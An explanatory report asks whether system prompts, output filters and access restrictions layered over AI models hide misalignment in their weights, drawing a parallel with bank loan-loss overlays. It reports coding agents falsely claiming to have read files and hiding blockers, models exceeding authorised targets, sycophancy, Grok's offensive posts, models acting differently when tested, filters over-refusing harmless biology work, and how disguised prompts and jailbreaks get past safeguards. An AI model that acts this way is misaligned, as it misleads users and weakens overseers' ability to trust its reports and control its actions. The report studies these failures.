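# Do runtime patches layered over trained models hide deeper misalignment?

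## Runtime patches and bank provision overlays: the basic ideas

A runtime patch changes an AI product's behaviour without changing the model inside it. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an instruction that the company added to its coding tool because a new model kept bringing up goblins. Developers use patches because writing an instruction takes far less time than retraining a model. The worry is that a patch can make a product look sound when the model inside it is not.

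Banks have a similar problem. They use statistical models to estimate how much they will lose on their loans, and managers then adjust the results by hand. These adjustments are called overlays. Supervisors and auditors have studied them for years, and their findings are evidence of what happens when people correct a model's results without changing the model.

### Trained model and deployed system

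Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The trained model is the network with those weights and no added instructions or filters. People almost always use a deployed system, which is the trained model together with everything the developer places around it in a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the example of a chatbot that a developer builds by combining a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface.

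One trained model can serve in several deployed systems. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic explained that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted in some areas. So a security question could get quite different answers from the two products although the weights were identical. (Anthropic put the share of sessions that triggered the safeguards at under 5%, and conceded that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.)

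Patches act at different points between the user's message and the answer. The first is the system prompt, also called the developer prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's message to instruct the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviour. Updates to it do not apply to the Claude API, through which other companies build on the model, so their products run on the same weights without that patch.

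The model generates its reply from the system prompt and the message together, so an instruction in the prompt works only as far as the model follows it. An output filter is a separate program, often itself a model, that checks the replies and blocks or replaces some of them. Some systems run a similar check on requests before they reach the model. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) screened each request to Fable 5.

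An ad hoc restriction limits access. After an incident, a developer may switch off a tool, close a topic or block a class of users, so that the requests that caused the trouble no longer reach the model or the model can no longer act on them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned version at Google DeepMind, in which only vetted groups can use a dangerous capability and a user who often triggers the safety monitors may lose access.

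Filters and restrictions have an advantage over a system prompt because they do not depend on the model following instructions, but they are still imperfect. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they note that some attacks get past them.

A patch's catch rate is the share of would-be failures that it prevents. Suppose a trained model would fail in 200 of every 10,000 conversations, and a filter stops 190 of those failures. The catch rate is 95%, and users see the other ten failures. A much better model that failed only ten times and had no filter would look the same from outside.

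### Misalignment, misuse and quirks

The underlying defect is the tendency in the trained model that the developer wants a patch to correct. It may be serious or trivial, and people who disagree about patches often have different defects in mind.

Misalignment is a trained model's tendency to act against what its developers and users intend. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it knows they are wrong. They interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias from training. They classify harm that the system did not foresee separately, as mistakes.

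In misuse, by contrast, the user seeks the harm, such as by asking for help attacking a power grid. A patch against misuse often withholds an ability that the developer is content for the model to have. Anthropic wanted cyberdefenders to have the same skills it withheld from the general public, so the safeguards on Fable 5 are not evidence that the model tends to cause harm unprompted. A patch over misalignment covers a tendency that nobody would want in any product. Wherever the patch is missing, ordinary use can trigger the behaviour.

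Other patches suppress harmless quirks, like the goblin metaphors. It matters little if that patch fails, because the result is only an odd metaphor, but the quirk may still be worth investigating.

An outsider who learns that a model has a runtime patch learns little about the model itself, because one patch can serve several purposes and its existence does not show which defect it covers. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment".

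People also disagree about what "alignment" means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants, defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. If alignment were only about the deployed system's behaviour, a patch with a catch rate of 100% would leave no misalignment to hide. The worry about hidden misalignment makes sense only if misalignment is a property of the trained model, and this report uses the term in that sense throughout.

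### Three senses of "hide"

When people say that a patch hides something, they may mean from users and the public, from outside testers, or from the developer's own staff. Each complaint calls for different evidence.

Users and the public usually cannot see the patches. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core system prompt, the one used for some chats with web search turned off. Even this is unusual. In April, Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. It is fair to criticize this secrecy, but the developer may still know exactly what each patch does and what it covers.

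Outside testers have a different problem, because a patch can change what they are measuring. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5, since the product refused some of their test prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench, so any score there would mostly measure Opus 4.8. Developers can avoid this problem. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models, both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered.

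A patch can also hide a defect from the people who built the system, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. A team that measures only the deployed system sees the failure rate fall after adding the patch and moves on to other work. A year later, another team builds a product on the same weights without the patch. This is probably the most worrying of the three cases for safety, because nobody knows there is still a defect to repair.

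The obvious safeguard is patched and unpatched testing, or measuring the same behaviour with the patch in place and with it removed. OpenAI has published results from the unpatched half of such a comparison. It gave two models difficult or impossible tasks, without the protections that surround them in production, and counted how often they went beyond their authorised targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. With the protections on, both figures might have been low, making the difference between the models much harder to see.

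### How a bank provides for loan losses

A bank knows that some of its borrowers will not repay, but not which ones. IFRS 9, an international accounting standard in force since January 2018, requires it to make a provision for those losses in advance, equal to the expected credit loss (ECL). Under the previous standard, banks recognised a loss only after it had occurred. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) wrote IFRS 9 partly to end that delay, according to its *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment* (2024).

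In its simplest form the calculation multiplies three numbers:

ECL = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within the period in question. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank will not recover, after allowing for any collateral. Exposure at default is the amount that the borrower will owe at that moment, which can be more than the borrower owes today. In one of the illustrative examples that the IFRS Foundation publishes with the standard, a group of credit card customers owes 20,000 and could draw another 10,000. The bank expects them to draw 5,000 of that before defaulting, so it uses an exposure of 25,000. (Full calculations also discount future losses to their present value.)

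The period depends on the loan's stage. A new loan normally starts in Stage 1, where the bank provides for 12-month losses, which are the part of the lifetime loss that results from defaults possible within 12 months of the reporting date. If the credit risk has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the bank must provide for losses over the loan's remaining life. The bank must also provide for lifetime losses on Stage 3 loans, which are already credit-impaired.

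Moving a loan from Stage 1 to Stage 2 can be expensive. IFRS Community's *Impairment of Financial Assets (IFRS 9)* gives the example of a $125,000 loan with five annual repayments, for which the 12-month loss is $2,224 and the lifetime loss is $6,722, about three times as much.

Banks are not allowed to wait for missed payments before making that move. In another of the IFRS Foundation's examples, a bank that mainly tracks late payments learns that several coal mines are likely to close. It identifies the mortgages of people who work in the mines and provides for lifetime losses on them, even where the borrowers are up to date. Under the standard, a bank should use what it knows, including information its routine measurements have missed, and overlays are one way to do this.

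### The overlay

Take a bank with £10 million of Stage 1 loans. Its model estimates a 1.5% probability of default over the next 12 months and a 50% loss on each default:

£10,000,000 × 1.5% × 50% = £75,000

The managers believe the model is missing something, perhaps a jump in energy prices with no precedent in its data, so they add £25,000. The provision is now £100,000, and a quarter of it is overlay. That is close to the share the European Central Bank (ECB) found for performing loans (Stages 1 and 2) at the banks it reviewed.

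An overlay is an adjustment that a bank makes to its loss model's output. UK supervisors use a broader term, post-model adjustment (PMA). A reader of the accounts who sees only the total provision cannot tell how much of it came from the model. If the model had estimated a default probability of 2%, the bank would have reached the same £100,000 without an overlay. Similarly, a user who sees ten failures in 10,000 conversations cannot tell a good model from a poor one with a good filter.

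### How far the parallel goes

In both fields, a model produces an output that somebody considers wrong, and a correction comes from outside. How closely the two match depends on the kind of patch. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) separates overlays, which a bank applies only after the model has run, from in-model adjustments, which change the inputs, parameters or calibration. By that standard, an output filter is the true counterpart of an overlay. A system prompt looks more like a change to the inputs, and retraining, which alters the weights, looks more like a change to the parameters.

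Bank overlays and AI patches still differ in at least three ways. An overlay is a sum of money, so a bank can state its size exactly, whereas developers can learn the size of an AI patch only through testing. A language model also responds to its system prompt, perhaps in ways the developer did not want, while a loan-loss model does not respond to its overlay. Finally, banks mostly use overlays for gaps in their data, such as risks too new to have a history, but an AI patch may cover something unwanted that the model learned thoroughly.

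Two answers to the main question are worth testing against the evidence from both fields. The first is that patches hide defects. A patch improves the visible result and so takes away the pressure to repair the model, but the defect is still there when someone removes or bypasses the patch. The second is that patches manage known limits. The developer or the bank understands what the model gets wrong but cannot yet correct it properly, and leaving the output alone would do more harm than patching it.

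Developers tend to describe their own practice in the second way. OpenAI calls alignment of the model the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. Shah and colleagues go further and design their outer defences for the case in which training has failed, treating the model as an untrusted insider. Developers who add a patch under that plan openly admit that the model may be faulty. The ECB considers overlays the best available solution where banks lack the data for a proper model, if the method is sound, but also a potential tool for managing reported earnings.

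A bank's £25,000 overlay may be a sensible response to an energy shock in its first year but a way of putting off work on the model by its fifth, and a runtime patch on an AI model can change in the same way. Much depends on whether anyone does a root-cause analysis, which is work to establish why a model fails rather than just correct its output. The bank can find out why its model missed the shock, and an AI developer can look for the part of training that produced the bad behaviour. Either can also decide that the corrected output is good enough and not investigate.

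## System prompts used to correct a model's behaviour

Developers who want to change a product's behaviour quickly usually edit its system prompt. They have used such edits to address trivial defects, such as a model's tendency to mention goblins, as well as serious ones, such as coding agents failing to report what went wrong.

### How an instruction changes the answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one, usually with some randomness. Over a whole answer, the weights θ and the user's message x together fix a probability for every possible answer y:

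p(y | x; θ)

With a system prompt s in front of the message, the probability becomes:

p(y | s, x; θ)

The weights are the same in both expressions. An instruction not to mention goblins makes goblin answers less likely because the model learned in training to produce text that obeys such instructions. Deleting the instruction restores the first distribution exactly. Retraining changes θ, so it can change the answers both with and without the prompt.

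An instruction's catch rate is an average over the messages people happened to send, so a different mix could give a very different figure. A developer who measures it on short chats learns little about how well the instruction works in coding sessions that run all day.

Developers generally want the system prompt to override anything the user writes later, but Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that no separate software enforces this. A model learns in training to give the system prompt precedence, and it can fail to do so by accident or because someone manipulates it. A corrective system prompt therefore relies on the same network that has the defect. This hardly matters for a verbal tic, but if the defect is a tendency to ignore instructions, adding another instruction is probably the worst way to correct it.

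### Where the correction fails

A system prompt can't correct the model's behaviour where the prompt is missing, as it is in other companies' products that use the model through an API. Those companies have no reason to copy the developer's correction unless they know about the defect. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Instructions can also fail when there are too many of them. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real text-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 "guardrails", which they define as instructions that a grader can mark as pass or fail. Each one required the model to output a particular piece of text when the user's message met some condition. Nobody tried to trick the models, and none of the rules conflicted. All five models tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, coped reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass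 rates fell towards zero as the number grew. The real system prompts they collected had 5.1 guardrails on average, and many had far more.

If a model obeys each of 20 instructions 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it obeys all 20 only 36% of the time when all of them apply. Instructions may also compete for the model's attention, so that adding a tenth corrective line makes the first nine less reliable. A developer who tests only the newest line would miss this decline.

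Mu and colleagues built a larger benchmark, RealGuardrails, from 14 system prompts based on real products. In many of its 239 handwritten cases, the user's request plainly conflicts with the prompt. In one, the prompt restricts the assistant to sales emails, and a user who wants to cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for a cold email to Tim Cook. GPT-4o declined, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Another 504 cases test a separate difficulty, long conversations. These cases fill the conversation with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to see whether the model still follows its system prompt.

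GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the handwritten cases and 54.6% of the distractors, while o3-mini passed 83.3% and 81.5%. The team tested the effect of length on a version of Llama that they had trained. It did worse as they added more examples in separate turns of conversation, but not when they put everything into one long message.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o suggests that newer reasoning models would score much higher, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current products. Models had trouble when there were many rules or many turns, and both conditions have if anything become more common, because agents now work through long tasks under long prompts.

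Training helped most. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on realistic examples of obedience to system prompts, then on pairs of good and bad responses so that it would prefer the good ones. Its score rose from 47.3% to 66.9% on the handwritten cases and from 61.9% to 81.0% on the distractors. So a developer who intends to correct behaviour only through prompts may still have to change the weights first, so that the model follows the prompts reliably.

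A prompt can also look very reliable on one kind of message and fail on another. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to turn each of 20 open-weight models into 21 narrow assistants, such as one that only books medical appointments. They then asked questions outside the assistant's job, first directly and then in disguise. For example, the appointment assistant should refuse to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction. When the researchers disguised this question as part of a compliance audit of a customer's "mixed-number transaction", the assistant answered it.

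The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.3% of the direct questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 69.7% and 4.2%. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model did best of the larger models on the disguised questions, refusing 76.4%, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate requests. Few ordinary users would disguise a question on purpose, but a developer who had tested only the direct questions would have credited the Qwen prompt with a 99% catch rate.

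Lei and colleagues regard staying on task as fundamentally a matter of the model's alignment, and offer prompting as a way to "suppress these failures". Their best method grounds the model in its system prompt again when the question arrives, which improved the overall score of Llama 3.3 70B by 41%. This takes little effort and is evidently worth doing, but it also means that the first copy of the instructions had much less effect than its author presumably assumed.

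### A prefix that nobody can read

A correction in the prompt can consist of vectors instead of words. A model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, before processing it. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) searched directly for 50 vectors that would make a model behave better when placed in front of every message. The model's weights stay frozen, so this is a runtime patch, even though the team had to use training methods to find the vectors.

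The search needs a second model that already behaves well. Call the faulty model M, the safer one M′ and the patch P. Ideally, the team would choose P to minimize the average of this quantity over many messages x:

KL( p(· | x; M′) ‖ p(· | P, x; M) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the patched model and the safer model would give every answer with the same probability. Computing it requires the exact probabilities from both models, which a company may not have if it can access the safer model only through an API. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate it in two stages. They first adjust P so that M imitates answers from M′. Then they pair a safe answer from M′ with an unsafe answer from M to the same message, and adjust P until M favours the safe one.

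On Llama-2-7B, the patch cut toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights inside the model. The patch had about 200 times fewer trainable parameters than LoRA, equal to 0.003% of the model's size, and slowed the model by 2.5%, compared with 24% for LoRA. An ordinary written instruction to generate safe responses helped only slightly. The patched models also resisted automated attempts to break their safeguards about as well as the safer models did.

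By this measure, a patch can be nearly as effective as a modest amount of retraining. Combining patches worked much less well. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity patch reduced the model's toxic rate from 100% to 43%. Averaging that patch with one built against gender bias returned the rate to 100%, and placing the two side by side gave 83%. The best compromise, at 58%, was to train a single patch on toxicity first and then on bias, with some of the toxicity examples mixed back in.

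The bias patch alone reduced the toxic rate to zero, but the quality of the text also deteriorated sharply, so Arif and colleagues warn against treating the result as a success. A team that tracked only toxicity would have picked the bias patch as the best toxicity patch.

They recommend these prefixes as a bridge between major releases and as a complement to full alignment. One disadvantage is that no one can learn anything from the 50 vectors about the defect they cover unless the developer documents it, whereas anyone who sees a written prompt can at least guess its purpose.

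### The goblins

The goblin instruction in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, is probably the best-documented prompt patch, because OpenAI published its whole investigation. The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not yet look for the cause.

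Goblin mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time most of them came from one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which makes goblins about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt could explain only part of this, so OpenAI examined the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward signal scores them, and the weights shift towards the answers that score well. Researchers compared answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

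That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The team tracked the model through training anyway, both with the prompt and without it, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. Reinforcement learning had not kept the habit where it was rewarded. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made things worse: some of the model's own answers, goblins included, went into the material for later rounds of training. A search of GPT-5.5's training data turned up many goblins and gremlins, and also raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

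In March 2026 OpenAI retired Nerdy, and mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, which OpenAI attributes to the retirement. The model still had the habit, but the prompt that brought it out most strongly was gone. Someone who saw only the graph of mentions in ChatGPT could easily have concluded that OpenAI had repaired the model.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality option, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tried the model in Codex. Since it was too late to change the training run, OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt.

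When OpenAI wrote the patch, it already knew what the defect was, where it came from and why the proper repair would have to wait for a later model. It also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines in its instructions, so anyone can compare the patched and unpatched product. OpenAI's account does not include how often the instruction prevents the defect, which would have been easy to measure.

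This is good practice, though goblins are an easy case because a word search finds them, readers notice them, and a company loses little by admitting to them. The November figures are more concerning because OpenAI had measured the habit months before it understood it. Since the habit looked harmless, the reward that caused it stayed in place while the company trained further models. If the same reward had encouraged something that no word search could find, it is unclear what would have prompted the second investigation.

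### GPT-4o, Grok and GPT-6.2

In April 2025 OpenAI used a system prompt change as a stopgap for about a day. An update to GPT-4o on 25 April had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed whatever they proposed, including bad decisions. According to OpenAI, staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about another day.

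OpenAI traced the problem to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and the other results looked good. The prompt change did not hide any of this, mainly because OpenAI never relied on it as the solution. It could return to an older set of weights. A developer whose models have had a defect for several generations cannot do that, and a stopgap can then stay in place for a long time.

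The system prompt contributed to misbehaviour by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change, began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit them without review.

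In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds the bot. The update had been live for 16 hours and had restored some old instructions. According to these instructions, Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and should match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI deleted them and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

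If xAI is right, editing the prompt fixed the source of the problem in both cases rather than patching over misalignment. This is convincing for May, when the model was more or less instructed to behave as it did, but less so for July. In the notation above, the answers depend on s and θ together. Plenty of people could be told not to fear giving offence and to match the tone of a conversation without ending up praising Hitler, and one would hope for the same from a well-trained model. The July instructions may have triggered a tendency that was already in the weights. Researchers could test this by giving the same instructions and posts to other models, and to an earlier Grok, and seeing which of them went as far.

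The most recent of the three cases is also the most serious for the question of hidden defects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares two models released in November 2026 with their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new models did about as well on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, has a separate page for the relevant test, under the name "Blocker Deception".

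OpenAI disclosed both the defect and the patch here, as it did with the goblins. Users notice a stray goblin immediately, but when a coding agent skips a step without reporting it, the user sees a normal report and may find out weeks later or never. User complaints will therefore give OpenAI very little idea of how many omissions still occur despite the instructions.

This type of failure was already common before GPT-6.2 came out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text, and compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those, or roughly half of all runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. The researchers had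 planted defects in the files, and agents that overclaimed missed them almost twice as often as agents that had opened every file.

The Codex instructions also apply only to Codex. A company that uses GPT-6.2 through the API will write similar instructions only if someone there has read the announcement closely. This gap matters more here than it would for a verbal habit, because other people use the agent's reports to make decisions.

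*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card, is gloomier about the test results as a whole. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so treats a similar score from a new generation as a decline. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. The measured benefit of the Codex instructions should therefore also be treated with caution, because if the model reports obstacles more faithfully when it suspects a test, the improvement in ordinary use could be smaller.

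### Lines that come and go in Claude's prompts

Anthropic's published system prompts let readers track corrective instructions from one model to the next. In July 2024, the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included a rule against filler openings, specifically against starting a response with "Certainly". The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, no longer had that rule but had other corrections, including two recognizable as fixes for well-known failures of the time. Claude was to number each letter before answering when asked to count the letters in a word. It was also to quote every condition of a classic puzzle word for word before answering, in case the puzzle was a variant of the famous one.

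The prompt for Claude 4, in May 2025, had neither of them, but it had a new rule against opening a reply by calling the user's question good, great or fascinating. These words differ from "Certainly", but the complaint was much the same, which suggests that the way Claude starts its answers still needed correcting after the earlier rule was removed.

Some lines last much longer. Claude 3.7's prompt discouraged lists, Claude 4's told it not to use bullet points in reports and explanations unless the user wanted them, and the prompts for later models discussed excessive formatting at greater length. Claude 4's prompt also named the winner of the November 2024 American presidential election, and Anthropic kept that line for other models released the same year as Claude 4. The election line supplies a fact that the training data may have covered thinly, and it can be removed once a new model's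 training data includes the result. The formatting line counters a tendency that several rounds of training have evidently not removed, or that Anthropic has chosen to leave alone because customers who use the API may like bullet points.

The letter-counting instruction may well have disappeared because the model itself was fixed, but there are other explanations. Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which serves the same purpose as the instruction. Anthropic may have decided that the failure was too rare to justify space in a crowded prompt. It could also have moved the instruction elsewhere, since it publishes only the core version of the prompt.

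Outsiders can partly check this. Through the API, a researcher can give a new model the old puzzles with no instructions, then again with the published prompt. If the model fails without the prompt and succeeds with it, the defect is still there and another line in the prompt is compensating for it. If it succeeds both times, the old instruction had probably become unnecessary, at least for the puzzles tested.

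## Output filters and emergency restrictions

An output filter works even when the model ignores its instructions, but only if the filter can recognize a bad answer. A recipe for a chemical weapon is fairly easy to recognize, while a lie is much harder.

### How a filter decides

The filter scores each answer, usually by estimating the probability that it is harmful. If the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen, the system blocks the answer or replaces it, perhaps with a standard refusal or another model's reply.

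Many products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter cannot wait for the end. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic filter that estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this score passes a threshold. The filter also depends on the software around it. In one test, somebody seemed to have beaten the filter, until the team found a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

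Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers and also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that a model writes 1,000,000 answers and 1% of them are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest:

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
| All answers | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

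The filter reduces the rate of harmful answers reaching users from one in 100 to about one in 2,000, but about a third of what it blocks is harmless.

The share of blocked answers that are harmless depends heavily on how common the harm is. If only 0.1% of a million answers are harmful, the same filter catches 950 of them, misses 50 and wrongly blocks 4,995 others, so 84% of what it blocks is harmless. A raw count of blocked answers is therefore a poor measure of the underlying defect. Requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer, so a developer who wants to filter them has to make wrongful blocks extremely rare or accept that nearly all blocks will be wrongful.

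### What developers report

Sharma and colleagues built their filters mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The chemical weapons version allows a model to explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The team used a language model to turn the list into many example questions and answers, then trained two classifiers on them, one to check requests and one to check answers.

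The list of allowed content matters because harmful and legitimate requests often share a topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter that anyone can download, gives cyber abuse, violence and self-harm as examples. A filter that had learned only to spot those topics would also block journalists, historians and people supporting victims.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, but the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did. The team then built an improved version and tested it with automated attacks instead of the long human test. It blocked 95% of the attacks, compared with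 14% for the same model without filters. The filters raised refusals on real Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 95% also includes attacks that the model would have refused without the filters, so it is not exactly the filters' catch rate. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys how the large developers screen traffic, reports that 86% of attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the two figures happen to agree here.

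The 0.38% figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them. It is also an average over all users, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those, the filters would refuse 38% of them.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor whose classifier reads each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. The new system cost about 50% more to run than the previous one, but it roughly halved the rate at which paid attackers found serious gaps, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. The second rate is uncertain because it is based on only two gaps.

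The team then reduced the compute needed for filtering by checking in two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and examines everything, passing anything suspicious to a better classifier that uses more. The first can be oversensitive because its flags don't trigger refusals on their own. In the first version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and compute fell by a factor of 5.4. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. This version uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single-classifier design. If the 23.7% reported in 2025 is a fair starting point, filtering now adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

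The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, and in 1,700 hours of attacks no one found a technique that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is a large improvement on every count, but not a guarantee against jailbreaks. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

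Google's design, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), is similar. It pairs a probe with a language model and uses two thresholds. The language model judges cases that score between the thresholds, and the probe decides the rest. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money because the probe decides more cases. According to *Exstill*, the probe passes about 8% of traffic to the language model.

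Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 precautions. In its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude 4 You*, the company describes them as a defence against people misusing Claude to develop or acquire weapons. It promises that Claude will refuse only on "a very narrow set of topics".

Those topics may not seem narrow to a biologist. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, tested two Claude models on 844 records of toxins and harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless records, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Some of Sonnet's refusals may come from its training rather than a filter, but the difference matters little to a researcher who needs an answer. *BioFirewall* also cautions that a refusal does not establish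 that the model recognized a hazard; Sonnet could have been reacting to the general subject.

### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous tendencies

A weapons filter may not cover a defect in the model. A model can explain how to purify a dangerous chemical because it learned the same chemistry that makes it useful to a pharmacist, and removing that knowledge would make the model worse for nearly everyone. A developer can reasonably keep such a filter forever, and the filter hides nothing as long as the developer is open about it.

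Developers also train their models to refuse these requests, and the filter does cover for weak refusal training. The unfiltered model in Sharma and colleagues' test refused only 14% of the attacks. Retraining was not an easy alternative. In early experiments, the team trained a model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code. Still, the weakness is that people can prompt the model into helping them, and it does little harm until somebody tries. Sharma and colleagues also published the 14% figure, so they did not hide the weakness.

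Anthropic distinguishes misuse by humans from misalignment in the model. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covers sabotage by the model and excludes threats in which humans deliberately cause the harm. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports on violations of the usage policy and assesses alignment separately.

A filter for deception or sabotage does cover misalignment, but it is harder to train than a filter for weapons instructions because training requires labelled examples. Experts can recognise and label instructions for making a weapon. A false statement, however, can look exactly like a true one, and a flaw that a model deliberately put into a program can look like an ordinary bug. Shah and colleagues' example of misalignment was a model whose confident wrong answers pass human checking. Those answers would also pass a filter trained on the same people's judgement.

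How well an output filter works depends heavily on the information it has. Many of the coding agents that Smyth and colleagues tested reported having read files they had never opened. A filter that checked only the final report would miss this, but one that also had the record of opened files could easily catch it. This works only when the false claim is about something on record. If an agent opened every file and then misdescribed the contents, the filter would have to read the files too, and would soon be redoing the agent's whole job.

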